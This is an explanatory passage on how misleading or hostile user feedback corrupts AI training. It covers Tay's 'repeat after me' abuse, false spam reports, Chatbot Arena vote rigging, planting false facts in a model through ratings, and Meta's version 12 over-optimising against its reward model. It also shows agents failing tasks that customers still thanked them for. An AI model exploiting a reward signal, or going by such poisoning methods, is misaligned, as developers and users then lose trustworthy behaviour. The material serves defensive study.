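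A larger model is not necessarily better at interpreting people's reactions. The model that labelled the training data had 32 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the reader model, but it classed about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval. It had written those reactions itself and was meant to make them unhappy.

With the new reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with about 63 for runs with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they did no better than models that judged themselves. The runs with true outcomes still averaged about 62.

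Bad lessons do not seem to explain this decline, since only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failures. A plausible but unproven cause is that there were too few lessons. The system accepted about two a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with true outcomes, and learned from only 10% to 13% of the model's successful attempts. However, in an earlier experiment with users who reacted plainly, most runs kept their gains for two weeks on no more than seven lessons in total. Kongsilp suggests testing whether scarcity alone is enough to cause the decline by limiting a judge that knows the true outcomes to two lessons a day.

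### Customers who could not see the result

The WebShop users always knew whether the purchase was right. In another experiment, the model worked as a customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which success depends on the final state of a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, saw only the conversation, so the agent could use the wrong payment method or break a rule without the customer noticing.

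The model practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with the two-question reader as judge. It learned from the conversations that the reader accepted, but 80% of these were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer said that was all they needed. The reader correctly interpreted this as full approval, with 99% confidence.

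In three runs with a larger model of 1.7 billion parameters, the average share of exam tasks completed fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, in three runs where the model learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks, so uneven training examples may have caused some of the decline. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

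The difference between the two judges was clearer on airline tasks, where all three runs that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions averaged 2%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's airline and retail scores did not change under either judge. There was no comparison run without training, so the falls are measured only against each run's starting score.

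### Correct reading and informed reactions

The polite shopper and the satisfied airline customer can produce identical log entries, but the two cases need different remedies. The shopper knew the purchase had failed, so a system better at interpreting reactions could have detected the failure. The airline customer sincerely believed the task was complete, so even a system that interpreted the reaction perfectly would have reported approval.

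How well a customer's thanks indicate that a task succeeded depends on what the customer can check. Before any training, Kongsilp had the reader assess the endings of 292 customer-service conversations. It found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after only 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones.

Suppose a quarter of the tasks in each field succeed, so the odds of success are 1 to 3. Approval in retail multiplies those odds by 50/6, or about 8.3, which raises the probability of success from 25% to 74%. Approval in airline service multiplies them by 6/30, or 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 6%. These figures are rough because the reader gave only 34 positive verdicts, but a thank-you from an airline customer seems to have been evidence of failure. This is possibly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the request,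 and a customer may be annoyed by an agent who follows the rules and thank one who breaks them.

### Showing people the outcome before they rate

The white lines around the robot hand gave raters information they had lacked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to chatbots that give advice. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the buyer's needs. A language model supplied both sets of ratings.

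Two hundred people then each tried one of the two assistants. They had to find a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see the specifications. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

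| Assistant trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with how well the purchase met the person's needs.

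Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes can be imperfect as long as they are independent of what the assistant told the user, because the assistant then gains nothing by exaggerating. This is easier to arrange for a television's resolution than for advice whose effects take years or depend on many later decisions. The researchers say such cases will need more elaborate simulations. The method would not have helped with the polite shoppers in WebShop, who already knew they were leaving with nothing.

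## False and hostile feedback

Some people mislead a system on purpose, for amusement or profit, unlike the polite shopper and the satisfied airline customer, who meant no harm.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American and talked with people on Twitter and two messaging apps. According to PCWorld, Tay grew out of XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that 40 million people in China were using. Within a day of its release, Tay had posted racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He admitted that the company had made a "critical oversight" in preparing for this kind of attack.

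In the popular account, trolls taught Tay to be racist. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says Tay "internalized" the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Microsoft's first statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, encouraged this reading by linking the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning.

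Much of Tay's worst output required no learning. The Verge, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies. A user could write "repeat after me", and Tay would post whatever came next. Tay also gave some strange replies without being told to repeat anything. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". That reply doesn't prove that trolls had taught Tay anything, because a chatbot can also produce such a sentence from the text it was originally trained on.

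Better evidence would be an offensive phrase that one user taught Tay and that Tay later used with someone who had not mentioned it. Microsoft's statement contains no such example and does not explain how the attack worked. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". It is well established that people deliberately made Tay post abuse, but it is unclear how much their messages changed the model. This matters for the remedy because removing the repeat command would have stopped the copied tweets, while abuse that Tay had learned would have required a filter on its training data.

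### BlenderBot 3's users and their flags

Unlike Microsoft, Meta measured how many conversations with its chatbot were adversarial. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3 from August to November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. They counted 60,128 adversarial conversations (26%), which the paper's introduction rounds up to 30%. The researchers describe the 5% threshold as relatively arbitrary, and the adversarial conversations include those with people who were testing the chatbot as well as people who were abusing it.

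The figure also depends on the circumstances of the launch. Users were much less hostile in a small trial before the press covered BlenderBot 3. After the launch, many conversations were about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

Users who write abusive messages do not necessarily give false feedback. Thirty-one percent of users reacted to at least one of the chatbot's messages, and they could choose a reason when they gave a thumbs down. The table shows how often Meta's crowdworkers judged the replies to be good by majority vote.

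| User's reaction to the reply | Judged good, all conversations | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Flagged as off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Flagged for another reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

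Malice cannot explain most of these disagreements, because they were about as common in standard conversations as in adversarial ones. For three of the four kinds of flag, the crowdworkers agreed with users slightly more often in adversarial conversations, partly because the chatbot's replies were worse there, so even a random flag was more likely to land on a bad one. Among replies without feedback, 15.2% were bad in standard conversations and 23.4% in adversarial ones. Among replies flagged as nonsensical, 45.6% and 51.8% were bad, or 3.0 and 2.2 times the rates for replies without feedback. Flags from adversarial conversations were therefore less informative but still much better than chance. Xu and colleagues also suggest that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine.

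Honest people can disagree about a reply for many reasons. Suppose a user in Oregon asks about the weather in Portland and the chatbot describes the weather in Maine's Portland. The user flags the answer as nonsensical, while a crowdworker who doesn't know where the user lives finds it sensible. People also differ in what offends them, and a user may pick the wrong reason from the menu. The majority of crowdworkers can also be mistaken, so 53.2% is a rate of disagreement, not of user error.

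### Training BlenderBot 3x on the same conversations

Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They first built reward models to predict whether people would judge a message good. A model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users was right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% when the researchers removed all feedback from users who disagreed with the model too often. A model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgments did better, at 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, since they also supplied the test answers.

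The final reward model also learned from existing collections of safe and unsafe text. It labelled every past reply from the chatbot as good or bad, and training then made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In trials with a smaller chatbot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not significantly improve it, but using a reward model built from the same ratings helped. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model filling in missing ratings and smoothing out inconsistent ones.

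For the full-sized chatbot, the researchers also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the chatbot's replies to be good after three rounds of training, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Ordinary users also liked more of its replies (3.47% compared with 2.12%) and disliked fewer (1.40% compared with 1.63%). This is good evidence that data from a partly hostile public can improve a chatbot, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the crowdworkers' judgments and the safety data also contributed.

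The crowdworkers' final test also used only conversations that were safe up to that point. In the trials with the smaller chatbot, the reward model's labels did not make replies safer in hostile conversations. In the most adversarial group, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then added examples in which the chatbot politely declined to continue with an unsafe subject, and counterexamples to stop it from doing this in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the reward model's score for ordinary conversation did not drop.

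### Finding trolls by cross-validation

The filter that removed unreliable users came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They built a benchmark called SafetyMix to test how well a program can learn from a mix of honest users, called helpers, and trolls. The program had to learn to tell safe text from unsafe text. The texts came from real people, but the researchers assigned them to simulated users and falsified some of the labels, so they knew which labels were wrong.

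Each program learned from only 200 examples, about ten per user. Half of the users were trolls, except in the all-honest condition. An ordinary troll submitted ordinary text and reversed 80% of the labels. A "master troll" reversed labels at the same rate but submitted text written to be hard to classify, such as an insult without any rude words. A "lazy troll" gave random labels 80% of the time. Other trolls marked everything safe or everything unsafe. A "gaslight troll" submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe text and marked all of it safe.

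The filters use cross-validation to find suspicious labels. The software divides the examples into several parts, say five, trains a model on four of them, and uses that model to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this for each part. The software leaves the part being checked out of training because a model trained on a false label might reproduce it. A label is suspicious if it differs from the prediction.

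Removal by example deletes each suspicious label. Removal by user deletes everything from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. Combined removal first deletes the worst users, then the suspicious labels of those who remain. The software trains the final model on what is left. The table gives the final models' error rates on 1,000 correctly labelled texts. Each figure is the average of the error rates for safe and unsafe text, so guessing would score 50%.

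| Users mixed with helpers | Standard training | Removal by example | Removal by user | Combined removal | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
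| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Perfect removal uses the researchers' knowledge of which labels were false. It still leaves an 8% error with ordinary trolls because the program has fewer examples to learn from. Combined removal comes fairly close to this limit because a troll who lies repeatedly gives the filter several chances to detect the lies. Removing whole users without checking individual labels works less well, partly because it also discards part-time trolls' correct labels.

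Every removal method increased the error when the trolls supplied only unsafe text marked safe. Combined removal raised it from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the text is difficult and partly because no similar text has a correct label. A model trained on veiled insults labeled only "safe" will predict "safe" for the next one, so the false label matches the prediction and the filter does not flag it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removal by user found 63% of these trolls' examples without discarding any honest ones, yet produced the highest error of all. The paper does not explain this result.

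SafetyMix is a demanding test, with few examples and as many trolls as honest users. The researchers also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. A filter that considered a user's other messages was better at finding poor messages than one that judged each message separately. However, this experiment concerned what users wrote, not whether their feedback was true.

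### False "not spam" reports

Spammers who want to get past an email filter have a reason to give it false feedback. When a Gmail user reports that a message is not spam, the report can help train the filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them made the filter worse, so these attacks are not documented failures.

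One defence Bursztein recommends is limiting how much any user or internet address can contribute to the training data. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each submit 500 false reports, while 200,000 honest users submit two reports each. The false reports make up 56% of the total. If the system counts at most five reports from each account, their share falls to 1.2%. Unlike the SafetyMix filters, this limit works without identifying false labels. Attackers can respond by getting more accounts, and Bursztein describes a black market where people sell them.

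Engineers can apply the other two defences before a new filter replaces the old one. They can run both filters on the same email and look for unexpected differences. They can also require the new filter to correctly classify a fixed, carefully checked set of messages. This check can catch damage to the kinds of message in the set but may miss an attack that affects only a new kind of spam.

False reports can also harm the people or products they concern. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app. He advises companies not to penalise anyone based on feedback alone, and not to assume that whoever benefits from false praise is responsible for it. Attackers have bought fake approval for innocent people's content to get them punished.

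### Manipulated votes in model rankings

Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose between two language models' anonymous answers, then ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. The researchers found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, which defeats the anonymity. They then simulated the leaderboard using about 1.7 million past votes and added false ones.

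Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of eight cases. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had fewer votes, it took between 126 and 259. But an attacker also has to wait for the chosen model to appear, so raising the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 requests to cast 3,127 votes, and the site's operators can notice that many requests.

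*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with other strategies, some of which needed only hundreds of votes. Rankings are relative, so a vote between two other models can also help the model the attacker wants to promote. Both studies were simulations. Chatbot Arena already used protections such as bot detection, and its operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. False votes could also affect the reward models that researchers train on Chatbot Arena data.

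The first study describes defences developed with the operators. Requiring people to log in and limiting votes per account make an attack harder. The software can also compare each person's votes with those of typical users and investigate anyone whose pattern is very unlikely. This caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite was absent, but not those who followed the published ranking. The operators could catch the second group by publishing a slightly falsified ranking and watching for people who followed the errors, but this would also mislead honest readers.

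### False facts from a single user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in a simulation that one hostile user can plant false facts in a model using only what any customer can do, which is write prompts and rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers often assume that other users' feedback will outweigh such an attack. The simulated attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and rewarded it whenever it did. After training on a mixture of this feedback and ordinary data, the model repeated invented facts in other conversations. The method also worked for false financial news and insecure programming habits.

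Hundreds of such interactions were enough to produce the effect in models with about seven billion parameters. To find the upper limit of the effect, the researchers also placed false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

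In the upper-limit experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were false, a far larger share than one person could contribute to a major chatbot's data. But the overall share may not be what matters. Suppose one user contributes 200 of the million reactions a developer collects, all about an animal that does not exist. They are only 0.02% of the data but all of the data about that animal, so no other user's feedback will contradict them. Hillel and colleagues also cite research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. A limit on contributions per user would therefore help most if it also applied to each subject.

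Nobody in these studies attacked a commercial chatbot, and the evidence on how easily larger systems can be misled is mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a stored dataset may need a large number of them. It also observes that defences for this kind of training mostly address random errors rather than deliberate attacks. It proposes methods that can withstand a limited number of reversed preferences.

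### Honest users who disagree

Filters also remove honest feedback. In SafetyMix, when everyone was honest, the three removal methods raised the error from 4% to between 5% and 6%. With ordinary trolls, only 54% of the labels deleted by combined removal were false. The program still improved because keeping those false labels would have done more harm than losing the correct ones.

These figures make the filter easy to justify. Combined removal raises the error by one percentage point if everyone is honest and lowers it by 19 if half the users are ordinary trolls, so it reduces the expected error if the chance of such an attack is above 5%. But SafetyMix is built on the assumption that every text has one correct label. It therefore contains no honest dissenters, and removing a helper's label only loses one more example of something other helpers have also taught.

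Real users may disagree consistently and for good reason. Suppose a system removes anyone who disagrees with its model on more than 40% of labels. It keeps a careless rater who mislabels 20%. Another rater belongs to a religious minority and objects to jokes about it that most people consider harmless. She disagrees on 9 of 20 labels, so the system deletes all 20, including the 11 that nobody disputes. The next model has fewer examples of her view and will probably disagree even more with people like her. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training, so how quickly this would happen is unknown.

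The minority can also be right about matters of fact. eBay's shoppers noticed muddled bean names that the experts had missed, so a filter based on the experts' judgment would have deleted the more accurate feedback.

When attackers are rare, most of the people a test flags may be innocent. Suppose a voting site has 100,000 honest voters and 200 manipulators, and its test wrongly flags 1% of the honest voters and catches 80% of the manipulators. It flags 1,000 honest voters and 160 manipulators, so 86% of the people flagged are innocent. The test proposed for Chatbot Arena assumes that honest voters have similar preferences, so it would flag honest voters with unusual tastes more often than other honest voters.

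Ju and colleagues tested a gentler filter that gives each label a score:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of this probability for the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the system deletes labels that score below 0.5. An unusual label with an f of 0.3 scores 0.6 and is kept if the user's other labels average 0.9, but scores 0.25 and is deleted if they average 0.2. This filter did not raise the error when everyone was honest, but with ordinary trolls it left an error of 15%, compared with 12% for combined removal. It protects users who occasionally disagree with the majority, but not those whose values differ from the majority's on most of the subjects they rate.

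Some methods go further and reverse a suspected liar's answers. If a rater always picks the worse answer, reversing their choices makes them useful. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a system that learns whether to use, ignore or reverse each rater's answers. It warns that if hostile raters outnumber reliable ones, the system may reverse the wrong group's answers and learn the opposite of what it should. It also warns that if raters hold different but legitimate values, reversing a minority's answers would count their votes for the side they oppose.

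## How designers detect misleading feedback

The filters that catch trolls compare a user's labels with a model's predictions. Designers can also compare a rater's answers with the same person's earlier answers, with known answers, or with other people's. They can compare one measure of quality with another and count surface features of the outputs people choose. A robot can check whether a correction fits any of the goals in its model. None of these comparisons reveals an error that affects both sides equally.

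### The same rater twice

The simplest check is to have a rater judge the same item twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used this check in a study of chatbot answers that draw on personal information about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better".

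These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people choose wrongly. Suppose a rater has a true preference for each pair and picks the other answer with probability e, independently each time. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so the match rate is

(1 − e)² + e²

A match rate of 73.9% implies an error rate of about 15%, and 58.6% implies about 29%. Even a program that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would then match only about 85% of the recorded strong preferences. The researchers' reward model matched 72.8%. The estimate ignores ties and comes from few comparisons, but it shows why a designer should not expect a 100% match.

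The researchers built and tested their model only on strong preferences because slight preferences were so unstable. This reduces noise but also removes the close comparisons, which matter most when a product is nearly finished.

Repeating an item cannot reveal a stable bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again. Ou and colleagues cite research that divides noise in judgments into differences in people's general level, stable patterns in how they react to particular cases, and passing variation. Repeats measure only passing variation. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new judgments correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different people across the whole dataset, so some of the differences between people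 were lasting.

Designers can also repeat a pair of answers in reverse order to expose raters who favour whichever comes first. In any of these tests, a rater may choose differently because their goal has changed, as happened with one of the 3D artists.

### Questions with known answers

Designers can also ask questions they already know the answer to. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two chatbot responses were, and some of the pairs were identical. Anyone who rates these as different is probably not reading them. The study of personalised answers removed 151 of its 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

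Using more planted questions makes it easier to tell careful raters from guessers. Suppose each question has two options. A rater who guesses gets five out of five right about 3% of the time, but a careful rater with 90% accuracy does so only 59% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would exclude many careful raters. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 93% of careful raters pass and 5% of guessers do.

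Easy questions test whether raters are paying attention, but not how skilled they are. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), three experts and seven trained raters labelled the same chatbot responses on 20 attributes. The raters then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and labelled responses again, so the researchers could measure how much closer each rater's labels had moved to the experts'. Closer agreement with experts is an improvement only if the experts are right. eBay's experts, for example, overlooked muddled bean names that shoppers had noticed.

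Planted questions, whose correct answers the designer already knows, can expose a bias that all raters share, unlike methods that compare raters with each other. A designer can test for a preference for length by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. But the designer has to suspect the bias first, and the method doesn't work for questions of taste, which have no known answer. A hostile rater who recognises the test questions can also answer them honestly and lie on the rest.

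### Agreement corrected for chance

When several people judge the same item, designers usually measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who give the same answer to almost everything agree often without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked automatic annotations of 25 records of AI systems' work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. If two experts each mark 96% of items as correct, they would agree on 92.3% of items by chance (0.96² + 0.04²).

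The same paper reports a different correction, which assumes chance agreement is always 50%. It gives 0.853, which looks excellent. Both figures are calculated correctly, but neither shows whether the experts could recognise a faulty annotation, since they marked so few. A designer who cares about rare faults should measure agreement on those faults separately.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for ordered scales and when each rater sees only some of the items. In the study of similar responses, alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When the same raters saw a pair again in reverse order, none of their ratings changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. That is a loose test of consistency, but it suggests that the raters disagreed with each other about what counts as a similar meaning more than they changed their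 own minds.

The level of agreement among raters doesn't reveal its cause. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that low agreement can come from an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent raters. High agreement can also have different causes. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studied people who marked events in videos with and without AI suggestions. If agreement rises with the suggestions, people may have stopped differing by a trivial second or two about when an event begins, or they may have given up real differences about what the event was. The researchers therefore measured disagreement about timing and labels separately.

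### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability and the true answers together, without knowing any of the answers in advance. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded ones.

The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then calculates how often each rater disagrees with those answers and uses these error rates to re-estimate the most probable answers. The steps repeat until the results settle. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for signs of boredom, confusion and other states, used this method to combine its raters' votes.

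*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for the step that updates the answers:

P(answer k | votes) ∝ π(k) × the product of each rater's P(vote | k)

Here π(k) is how common answer k is overall, and P(vote | k) is the chance that the rater would cast this vote if k were true. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and vote "good", "bad" and "bad". Good and bad items are equally common. The calculation is

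Good: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

Bad: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The item is therefore good with probability 0.072/0.090, or 0.8, although the majority says it is bad. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the one with 0.9. When the method next updates the raters' accuracies, it counts the first rater's answer on this item as 0.8 of a correct answer and each of the others' as 0.2.

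The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can recognise a rater who often passes bad work but seldom rejects good work. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is, and gives the probability of a correct label as

1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. The method therefore does not treat a rater as careless for missing an item that almost everyone finds hard.

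These methods need several people to judge the same items. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) points out that, with one label per item, Dawid–Skene simply returns that label. Dawid–Skene is therefore unsuitable for most product logs, where only the user who received a chatbot's reply can react to it.

### Raters who share a bias

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose five people compare 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 70 of them. Four raters always choose the longer answer, and the fifth always chooses the better one. The majority picks the longer answer every time, so the method starts by estimating that the four are 100% accurate and the fifth is 70% accurate. Using those estimates, it chooses the majority's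 answers again, and later rounds change nothing. In fact, the four are 70% accurate and the fifth is 100% accurate. Adding ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would produce the same result.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that adding judges doesn't always remove errors. In their example, the judges tend to vote as a bloc on one kind of item, sometimes for the wrong answer, and to split on the other kind. A method that assumes the judges vote independently treats a wrong bloc as overwhelming evidence. It keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, even though each judge is better than chance. A method that accounts for the blocs can identify the kind of item from the bloc's size, and its error rate shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes this method has the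 correct statistical model, which a designer would have to estimate. On three real tasks with six language-model judges, the researchers' version of the method did better than the classical methods.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independence a panel of nine language models had. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

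9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The researchers could calculate this only because they had the correct answers. The 51 items would have looked like the safest in the set to anyone who saw only the votes.

If designers can guess which bias the raters share, they can account for it when combining votes. *CARE* (2026) treats factors such as verbosity and formality as causes of votes separate from quality. Designers can also supply some correct answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models, which cannot form a majority when they disagree, and started the Dawid–Skene calculation from 400 human labels. Human labels help most if the people don't share the models' bias.

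Shared bias is also a problem when designers ask for second opinions one at a time. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and the software's estimate is based on reviewers approving 90% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. Two approvals raise the estimate to 92%, and five raise it to 99%. But if the label marks the longer answer as better and the reviewers like length, they may approve it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The approvals then contain no information, so the true probability is still 70%.

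Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that software that treats reviews as independent can assign near certainty to a wrong label when reviewers share a bias. Their system accounts for both possibilities, that the label is right or that the reviewers share a bias, and can request a new label instead of another review of the old one. They also derive conditions under which the new label shows which explanation is correct. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is small, and the proof that the system chooses the best action assumes that it starts with a correct model of the biases.

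### One label or three

Extra reviews cost money, so Meta tested whether its chatbot project needed them. Nie and colleagues took pairs of replies from real conversations and had three annotators judge each pair. They trained reward models on different versions of these labels and tested each model both against one randomly chosen label per pair and on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The table gives the accuracy of the kind of reward model Meta used in training.

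| Training labels | Test on single labels | Test on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |

All three trained models did about equally well on the unanimous pairs, so single labels were good enough for training. But single labels were too noisy for measuring progress. On the single-label test, the trained models looked little or no better than the untrained one.

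Random errors affect training and testing differently. In training, they partly cancel over many examples. In a test, they hide improvement. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a appears to have an accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)a

If 30% of test labels are wrong, a real gain of 4 percentage points shows up as 1.6. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore buy one label per example for training and several per example for the test set.

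The comparison has some weaknesses. The unanimous training set left out every disputed pair, and its smaller size may have cancelled the benefit of its cleaner labels. Unanimous pairs are also easier, since even the untrained model scored higher on them, so the test provides little evidence about close cases. Three annotators with the same taste would agree on the same wrong answer. Nie and colleagues add that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judging how engaging a conversation is, which is what they measured.

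### The failure of Meta's version 12

Designers can also check whether two measures of quality move together. Meta used reward models to compare each new chatbot's replies with the previous version's replies to the same prompts. It calculated the win rate, the share of comparisons the new version won, separately for conversations with the public and internal conversations with staff and contractors. A win rate of 50% means no change.

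Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, more than any earlier release, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth (how much users of the characters engaged with them) fell by 2.9%. The share of people using the characters hardly changed (+0.05%). Version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained version 12 so hard against the reward model that it produced kinds of replies the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also capped the win rate at 65% and aimed for 60%, because successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

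Meta's evidence for a win-rate ceiling of 65% is thin. Meta released eight versions after its launch, and only one clearly failed. The researchers did not train the same model to several win rates and release each one, which would have shown where the harm begins. They also changed their annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce emoji use, so the ceiling may not explain the recovery. Another company's win rates would depend on its own reward model and the version it compares against. The gap between the two groups of conversations is probably a more useful warning for other companies, because a real improvement in conversation should not usually make replies worse for one group. But Meta's evidence for that also comes from a single case.

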